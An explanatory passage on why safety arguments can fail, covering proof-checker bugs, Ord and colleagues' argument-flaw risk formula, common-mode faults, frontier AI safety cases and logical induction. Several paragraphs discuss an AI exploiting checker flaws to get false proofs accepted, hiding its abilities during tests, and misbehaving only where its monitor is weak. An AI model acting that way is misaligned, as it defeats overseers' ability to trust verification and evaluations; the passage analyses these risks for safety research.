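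Proof checkers have had bugs that let them accept false statements. The Rocq project, whose kernel checked Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries, keeps a public list of critical bugs, and several of them made it possible to prove a falsehood. Other failures came from outside the core that checks proofs, including the two critical tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in supporting software and in the handling of interruptions. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a version of a common compression library. In April 2026, Claude helped to test the program by running it 105 million times. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), published on jmason.ie, reports that the test found no memory errors in the program's own code but exposed two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that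 every compiled Lean program uses. That bug could make a verified program misbehave, but it did not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

An AI that tries to deceive the checker is a greater worry. Human users come across a flaw by accident, whereas a model rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof has a reason to look for one. The danger is greatest for Yudkowsky's plan, in which a self-improving AI proves that its own rewrites are safe. All the proofs would go through the same checker, so an AI that had found a flaw in it could get any rewrite approved. Using several independently written checkers would help, because a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each.

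### Which failures become rarer

Making machine-checked proofs easier to produce does the most to reduce mistakes in reasoning. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete version that Lean could check in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company used Claude to formalise 30 pages of its own mathematics and discovered that one of its protocols had a slightly weaker privacy property than it had claimed. The difference did not matter in practice. A checker might well have caught the error in the OMS proof before publication.

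Implementation failures should also become rarer, because developers can prove more of a program. IronFleet had the fewest unproved parts of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, and they found no bugs in its connecting code. Proofs about compiled code no longer depend on the compiler being right, but they still depend on a description of the processor and the operating system. Keles considers this a lot to take on trust.

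Wrong specifications are as harmful as before and could become more common. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and reviewers examined what they had proved. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine that way. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling a whole program verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, also find in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing the specification and the model is now the difficult part. Succinct found its definitions and assumptions harder to write than the proofs.

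Making proofs easier to produce can help a little with finding gaps in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may demand too little. For one function in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing rule about repeated requests, a number computers can now run easily. But the method works only because IronFleet's programmers had written the protection into the program and left it out of the specification. If they had left it out of both, the tool would have had no protection to remove and could not have exposed the gap.

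Making proofs easier to produce helps least with the world model. Writing the model out precisely can expose hidden assumptions, and a prover can find contradictions in it, but a consistent model can still be false. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor was consistent, and more proofs based on it would have repeated the same mistake about the 16-bit field. Somebody had to run the compiler and look at the instructions it produced to find the mistake.

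## How much does the chance of a flawed argument add to a stated risk?

An argument that has survived careful checking may still be wrong, and the chance of that can be much larger than the risk of harm it estimates. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; journal version 2010) works out the consequences. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. An estimate of the overall probability must also account for the chance that the argument is flawed.

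### Adding up the two ways to come to harm

An argument is either sound or flawed, so harm can happen in two ways that exclude each other. The probability of each is the chance of being in that situation times the chance of harm once there. Adding them gives

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is".

Suppose a report gives an upper bound of one in a billion on the chance of harm. Its readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a hundred chance of harm if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the risk. The case where the argument is sound contributes less than one in a billion, so the total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated bound.

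| Change | Stated bound | Chance of a flaw | Chance of harm if flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Proof that harm is impossible | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Much looser bound | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| More reliable argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in a million |
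| More dangerous failure | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Making the stated bound a thousand times looser hardly changes the total, and replacing it with a proof doesn't help either. The second term is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of harm if it is, so doubling either one doubles the term. But people usually know much less about the chance of harm, which could be almost anything between 0 and 1, so it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total.

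The formula also applies to proofs. A proof sets the first term, the risk if the argument is sound, to zero, but does not change the second, the risk from a flawed argument. It makes a system safer than a bound of one in a billion does only if the proof is also less likely to be flawed than the argument for the bound. Machine checking can reduce reasoning errors, but a proof may need a simpler and less accurate world model than a bound does.

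For ordinary risks the correction is too small to matter. Ord and colleagues give the example of a stated risk of 10 percent, which might become 10.001 percent. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but they point out that when the stated risk is one in a billion, practically any other estimate is higher.

### What the usual kinds of uncertainty leave out

Risk analysts already distinguish parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty. Someone calculating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know the asteroid's exact speed, which is parameter uncertainty, or whether the model can ignore the other planets, which is model uncertainty. The analyst can list the possibilities, give each a probability and average over them, but the average leaves out possibilities that nobody listed, like the delivery robot's camera that works only by day, and mistakes that nobody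 noticed.

Ord and colleagues therefore divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory and the calculations. It is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose and the calculations are correct:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations).

Each part has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A safety argument for an AI system has a fourth part that can fail, its specification. If each of the four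 parts has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about four in a thousand.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Other researchers' statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But some retractions are for misconduct, and physics may have fewer errors than biomedicine. One in a thousand is a reasonable starting estimate for a published argument when nothing else is known about it, but nobody has measured the rate for safety arguments.

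### The collider case

The paper's main example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. Critics feared that it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would turn the Earth into more strange matter. The main reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions, many at higher energies, for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

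The safety report for an earlier accelerator, the RHIC at Brookhaven in the United States, used a version of this argument. It drew on a calculation that the risk from strange matter was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that calculation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

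In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to notice on a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion seems to have been true despite the flaw.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept an expected 1,000 deaths in return for the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the existing safety report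 should not be the final word.

Ord presented the analysis at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano objected furiously, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, since people can deal with the consequences of other experiments later. When asked for another case where it would apply, Ord reluctantly said there was none.

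That reply weakens Mangano's objection but doesn't answer it. The paper gives a better reply, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world, but nobody knows how it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do it. Mangano was right that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw applies to almost everything, so that chance alone can't count against a collider. The case against the collider needs a separate reason to think that disaster is reasonably likely if the safety argument fails.

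Ord later told Reason that the overall estimate was between one in 10,000 and one in a million. If the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, this implies that the chance of disaster given a flawed argument was between one in ten and one in a thousand. The paper doesn't derive such numbers and says that people have very little idea what the value should be. A column in Physics World attacks warnings about colliders that rest on "unknown unknowns", comparing the people who give them to a chicken who announces that the sky is falling because an acorn *could have* hit her. This criticism fails against the formula, but it is fair against anyone who relies on imagination alone for the last input. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this doesn't settle the dispute because one would expect the same result if the risk had been one in 10,000.

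Ord and colleagues also applied their argument to itself. In another of their examples, the stated risk is one in a billion, and their method raises it to one in a million. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the stated figure at face value. Averaging the two figures, with 10 percent of the weight on the higher one, still gives about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated risk.

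### Where could the chance of harm after a failure come from?

One way to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed is to use the risk people would have assigned before they saw it, since a worthless argument should leave that estimate roughly unchanged. An argument with a one in a thousand chance of failing can then reduce the risk at most about a thousandfold. Someone who began with a one in ten chance of catastrophe can't get below one in 10,000 this way, however small the stated bound.

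Experience with similar systems is a better source where it exists. Suppose the delivery robot has a model bound of one collision in a million deliveries, and again a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the robot hits somebody in one delivery in a hundred. The risk for the first delivery is then about one in 91,000. But a robot with that collision rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500 test deliveries without a collision. After 500 clean tests, the chance that the argument is flawed drops to about seven in a million, and the risk per delivery is close to the stated one in a million again. Testing works here because the flaw shows up quickly and people survive to correct it, so nobody can use trial and error to learn about a failure that kills everyone.

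Flawed proofs in mathematics usually have true conclusions, and the RHIC argument apparently did too. There is reason to expect flawed safety arguments for advanced AI to be wrong more often, because the flaw and the danger can have the same cause. An AI that hides its abilities during tests is dangerous, and its deception also makes the safety argument based on those tests unsound. The chance of harm given such a flaw is therefore higher than it would be given an arithmetic error.

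### Two arguments instead of one

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can still be sound when the first is flawed. Suppose that each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of harm is one in 100 if every argument offered is flawed. With one argument, the total risk is one in 100,000. With two arguments whose flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 100 million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that both arguments share, the total risk is about one in a million, so the second argument reduces the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

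Giddings and Mangano defended the LHC with three arguments in 2008. The first was that black holes from the collider would evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth and other bodies, which have survived. The third was that if black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to swallow the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or white dwarfs and neutron stars would have disappeared long ago. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. The first two rely on theories of black holes and the third mostly on observations of stars, which makes a shared flaw less likely, although all three depend on the same general understanding of gravity.

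Arguments written by different people may still not be independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses this problem for safety software. Experiments had shown that programs written separately for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Multiplying the two failure rates then underestimates the chance that both programs fail, as with the delivery robot's camera and radar in snow.

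In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) calculate how doubt about independence affects the confidence gained by combining two pieces of evidence. Suppose testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90 percent. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubts multiply to 0.5 percent (5 percent times 10 percent), so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. With only 90 percent confidence that the methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this to 89.5 percent. That is too pessimistic, because testing alone gives 95 percent. Their formula for completely overlapping evidence would also give 95 percent. The second method therefore adds between 0 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on how much the two overlap.

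### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying is easier to justify. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The requirement was only that it fail at most once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. It might be perfect, meaning that no fault in its design will ever cause a critical failure.

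The primary system fails on a given demand with probability a, and the secondary system is imperfect with probability b. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if the primary system fails and the secondary system is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary one does. Whether the secondary system is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, and an engineer who already knows a and b would not change their estimate of the chance that the primary system fails on this demand after learning it. The chance that both fail is therefore at most a × b.

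In practice nobody knows a and b exactly, and an engineer's beliefs about them may be linked. If the primary system fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the developers of the secondary system may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability C for faults common to both systems and assume that such a fault always leads to failure. The bound becomes

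C + a × b.

With C at one in 100,000, a at one in a thousand and b at one in a hundred, the total risk (C plus the product of a and b) is about two in 100,000. Lowering a and b to one in 10,000 each cuts their product to one in 100 million, but C keeps the total just above one in 100,000. This is the argument-failure formula with the chance of harm after a failure set to 1. British assessors often reject claims of a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, partly because the supporting argument might be flawed. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) still regarded how an assessor's beliefs relate to one another as an unsolved part of the problem.

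Such common faults do occur. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines while there was plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The healthier of two computers was supposed to control the fuel pumps, but the one in control could not send its commands. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to disregard its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The fuel system and its backup warning both failed because their designs relied on the same mistaken test of whether a computer was healthy.

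A simple, formally verified monitor for a complex AI would have the same structure as the Sizewell system. But if the AI looked for weaknesses in its monitor and misbehaved only when it found one, its chance of failing would depend on whether the monitor was perfect, and the two probabilities could not simply be multiplied.

### Does review find the flaws?

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show a danger while another assesses the risk objectively. They expect such methods to reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases, but give no data. If reviewers catch nine in ten serious flaws, a clean review reduces the chance of a flaw from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. To reduce it a thousandfold, they would have to catch 999 in 1,000, but the experts on RHIC's safety missed a flaw for five years.

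*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argued that an AI could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of them. Six people spent about four person-months on the review.

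The reviewers found a problem in the theory itself, because serious harm doesn't require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers simply because the company had access to an important system and ordinary checks failed. The reviewers also judged that the test results gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use, partly because nothing showed that it wasn't deliberately performing badly. These findings show that an argument can be clearly written and open about its weak points and still rest on a doubtful premise, though they don't show that the model was dangerous. A review reduces the risk only if the developer then repairs the argument or changes the system.

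### How confident are developers of frontier AI?

DeepMind did not state how confident it was in the main claim of its safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had already tried to calculate a confidence level for another safety case. They distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it, much as a forecaster might predict sunshine and add that such forecasts are right 95 percent of the time. A developer can make a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", with low confidence, or a weaker one, such as "at most a Z percent chance of losses above X billion dollars", with higher confidence.

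Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. The argument for it had seven components, and all of them had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the claim, each component needed about 99.3 percent confidence, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They thought this would be extremely hard to reach, and the claim was only a small part of a full safety case. When they used illustrative figures for the components, multiplying them gave about 20 percent confidence in the claim, and a more cautious method gave zero.

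Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use, because they give very low values for almost any long argument. A more thorough argument with more steps can score worse. But they found that multiplying was correct in this example, because the developer has to detect the attack, then revise the safety case, then take the AI offline, and each step depends on the one before. Their result was again about 22 percent.

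Even 95 percent confidence in a safety argument would be low for a catastrophic risk, because it leaves a 5 percent chance that the argument fails. If the chance of harm in that case is one in a hundred, this adds one in 2,000 to the risk. To support a total risk of one in a million, the chance of harm after a failure would have to be below one in 50,000, and that figure would need a strong argument of its own.

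Some researchers doubt that such figures help. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour, and asks developers to record why they dismissed each doubt. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that work on AI safety cases focuses too much on tests just before release. In aviation, the safety case for an engine also rests on decisions made throughout its design. They fear that without a similar basis, an AI safety case would be "paper safety", merely confirming a decision already taken.

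Developers have mostly described the risk in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of their models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". A reader can't tell from this phrase how much of the risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic also argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still be very low, but anyone who accepts METR's judgement needs another reason to think so.

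## How can a reasoner give probabilities to mathematics it has not proved?

The formula that Ord and colleagues use for the probability that an argument is sound includes the probability that its calculations are correct. Whether a calculation is correct is a matter of logic, and ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every logical falsehood a probability of 0, so it does not allow a value such as 99.9 percent. Such a value expresses the doubt of people who have not finished checking. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not had the time or means to work out.

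*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why an observer who knows a computer's program might still be unsure what it will output. The output may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, in which case thinking harder won't help. Or the program may report whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which the observer can work out by calculation alone.

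Probability theory works well for the coin but not for the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. A statement that is true by logic alone follows from every other statement, so "the digit is 7" follows from "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

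Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 1, even before anyone has found the proof. People don't reason like this. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and expects readers to give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. That seems sensible, but it breaks the rule, and it isn't obvious which rules should replace it. Safety arguments need an answer because a verifier may run out of time before it can prove that a robot's controller is safe.

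### Early attempts

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described the probabilities that a reasoner with unlimited time should end up with. A coherent reasoner spreads its probability over "worlds", which are the consistent ways of making every sentence true or false. Theorems hold in every world and get probability 1, while a sentence that the axioms leave open holds in only some worlds. But a reasoner that is still approaching this ideal can give very bad probabilities. For example, it could give 100 percent to both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 3" until it finishes calculating the digit, and then correct them.

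Two papers from 2012 each proposed a coherent distribution for a reasoner to aim for. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) constructed one with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski later showed that no program can even approximate it. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) offered one that a program can approximate. His method builds a random theory one sentence at a time, favouring short sentences and discarding any that contradict those already chosen. The probability of a statement is the chance that the finished theory contains it.

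Both proposals fail on simple statistics. In notes on a workshop, Hahn considers a reasoner that knows nothing about a long list of statements except that 90 percent of them are true. It should give any particular statement on the list a probability of about 0.9. Under Demski's proposal, it instead gives about 0.5 to a statement that is short to write down, because the statement's negation is nearly as short and has nearly the same chance of entering the theory first. Such a reasoner could make little use of knowing that a tenth of pi's digits are sevens.

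A more successful attempt, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), presented an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the first digits of a series of enormous powers of three. About 30.1 percent of powers of three begin with a 1, so a reasoner who cannot calculate a particular power should give it about a 30.1 percent chance of beginning with a 1. The algorithm's probabilities approach that figure.

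A reasoner faces a further difficulty when it thinks about its own beliefs. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent system containing arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood. At a workshop held by MIRI, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole", which was to replace truth with probability. They required only that, whenever the reasoner's probability for a statement lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

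Suppose the sentence G means "the reasoner gives G a probability below one half". If the probability of G were below one half, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so the probability would be 1. If it were above one half, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so the probability would be 0. Only a probability of exactly one half avoids a contradiction. The reasoner can then be certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501 without being certain whether it is below one half. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" proves that such probabilities exist for a whole language, but the proof gives no way to compute them.

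### Why agent foundations researchers turned to probability

Much of this work came from agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers that MIRI pursued in the hope of making advanced AI reliable. The Löbian obstacle was a problem for the Friendly AI plan because a self-improving AI could not prove that its successors' proofs could be trusted. Yet mathematicians mostly trust the work they will do next year, though they can't prove it will be free of mistakes. If a reasoner could express this kind of trust as a probability, it might not need the proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

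A broader reason is that almost any practical reasoner knows programs whose outputs it can't predict. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote in the report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under this kind of uncertainty existed, and that building "highly reliable artificial reasoners" would require a better one. Programs that read each other's code face the same problem. FairBot, for example, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. Such a program either finds the proof within its time limit or does not, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, so it can't use strong evidence short of proof.

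### Trading in sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents for "the digit is a 7" corresponds to a probability of 10 percent. Prices change daily while a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

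The idea comes from an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner has not proved can also make a sure profit, so by this standard a rational reasoner must already know all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but limit the betting strategies the bookmaker can use.

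Each trader is a program that must compute its trading strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The strategy can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. For example, suppose nobody has calculated a certain digit, and the market charges 12 cents for each of the ten statements from "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9". A trader can sell one share of each and collect $1.20. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the trader will owe $1 and keep 20 cents, without ever learning which digit it is.

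Until the deductive process has proved that exactly one of the ten statements is true, nothing it has proved rules out a world in which all ten are true and the trader owes $10. The trader's position in that world is worth $1.20 − $10, or −$8.80. Once the proof appears, the position is worth 20 cents in every remaining world, and the trader can move on to another digit. If the market keeps making the mistake, the trader will have earned $200 after a thousand rounds without ever risking more than $8.80.

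A trader exploits a market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded. These gains and losses are the values of its position in every world that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

The criterion permits mistakes that give a trader only limited gains. If the market overprices the ten digits a hundred times and then stops, it loses $20 to the trader in the example, but the trader can't keep gaining from that mistake. The criterion also permits repeated mistakes that no efficient program can find. Pi's digits follow from a short formula, but no efficient trader can profit from a digit that it doesn't have time to calculate.

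### How the algorithm finds its prices

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues have to set prices that defeat every efficient trader, even though the traders react to those prices. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true at a price of 49 cents, so everybody should buy, but false at 50 cents, so everybody should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, this sentence would have no stable price. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

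On each day the algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every efficient trader. A program can make the list by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. It combines the copies into a single firm. Trader k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so all the weights together add up to at most 1.
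4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders can gain almost nothing in any world.

The last step uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the firm wants to buy at that price, or subtracts the number it wants to sell, keeping the result between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous and turns any list of prices into another such list, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it for $1, or sells it for $0, so it can't make a profit.

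A case with two traders shows how this works. Suppose one trader orders 0.1 − p shares of "the digit is a 7" at price p, and another orders 0.5 − p. They have weights of one half and one quarter. The firm's order is then

½(0.1 − p) + ¼(0.5 − p) = 0.175 − 0.75p,

which is zero at a price of about 23 cents. If the market sees many such digits and a tenth of them are sevens, the second trader keeps buying at too high a price and loses money. Its copies use up their budgets, starting with the smallest, and the price moves towards 10 cents. The process resembles Bayesian updating, with traders in the place of theories and money in the place of probability.

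A computer can't always write down the exact fixed point, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. That is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and at most $1 in total. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm's gains would also have no limit, because the firm contains a fixed fraction of that trader and the other copies can lose at most $2 between them. But the firm's gains can't exceed $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

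### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed their algorithm to be computable and impossible to exploit in practice. Those are two of the 17 properties, and ten others follow from them. The proof of each one describes a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The simplest property is *convergence*. If the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader who held at most one share could keep buying at the low price and selling at the high one, earning at least 20 cents each time. Since nobody can exploit the market, every price must settle down. The settled prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense, because otherwise a trader could profit from the inconsistency. Probability theory therefore describes the prices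 a reasoner should end with, though not how the reasoner gets to them. Every theorem ends at $1, every disprovable sentence ends at $0, and sentences that the axioms leave open end strictly in between.

The market can become confident in theorems that are easy to state long before anyone has proved them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For any single input n, we can prove it by running the program, which might take thousands of days. If the statements for each input are easy to generate and all provable, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept turning out to be true when Hardy checked them.

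When no efficient method can find a pattern beyond an overall frequency, prices approach that frequency. If sevens are as unpredictable as they seem, "the digit is a 7" will sell for about 10 cents until somebody calculates the digit. Logical inductors are also calibrated, which means that about 80 percent of the statements they price at around 80 cents are true. This holds only if the share of true statements converges. For example, statements might come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each group all true or all false depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but after any large group, the share of true statements so far will be far from 50 percent.

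The result closest to Friendly AI's concerns is *self-trust*. Roughly, if a logical inductor assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 percent, it already gives the statement at least 95 percent under that assumption. This doesn't lead to paradox, even for sentences about the inductor's own probabilities. The probability of a sentence that means "my probability on day n is below 80 percent" approaches 80 percent, and no efficient trader can predict on which side it will fall. Christiano and the others avoided the paradox in the same way in 2013, but a program can carry out this version.

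A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to the consistency of arithmetic. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows with n, the price on day n of "arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof shorter than this limit" approaches $1 as n increases. The price of "arithmetic is consistent", which sets no limit on length, converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. Yudkowsky worried in 2005 that the logic might contain a hidden contradiction, and logical induction gives that possibility a probability without ruling it out.

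The self-trust theorem shows that a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in its future beliefs without a proof that they will be right. It does not show that an AI can safely approve its own successor. The theorem compares a reasoner's probabilities today with the same reasoner's probabilities later, but a successor may run a different program, and the danger comes from its actions. For an AI that rewrites itself a million times, someone would still have to show how quickly its confidence in its future beliefs becomes justified.

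### No guarantee on any particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example sets every probability to zero on day 23, but the result also covers changing the probabilities for the first billion days. If people used a logical inductor to estimate the probability that a controller's program will ever issue a dangerous command, it could answer zero on every day that mattered to them and still be a logical inductor.

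No program can calculate in general how long the algorithm in "Logical Induction" takes to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline for every theorem and every level of accuracy, such as a day after which the theorem's price stays above 99 cents. We could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is still too low after a deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1 and eventually misses a deadline for some level of accuracy. But logicians have known since 1936 that no such test for provability exists.

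The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It tries candidate prices by brute force and checks each candidate against every way of making the traded sentences true or false. For 100 sentences, that is about 10³⁰ combinations per candidate. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has no way to prioritize questions either, so an engineer who needs to know by Friday whether one controller is safe can't direct it to concentrate on that question.

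Gaifman wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general law as it sees more and more examples, and eventually all of them. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. If the axioms can't prove that a program is fault-free, a logical inductor may therefore never become certain that it is, even after observing it run forever without a fault.

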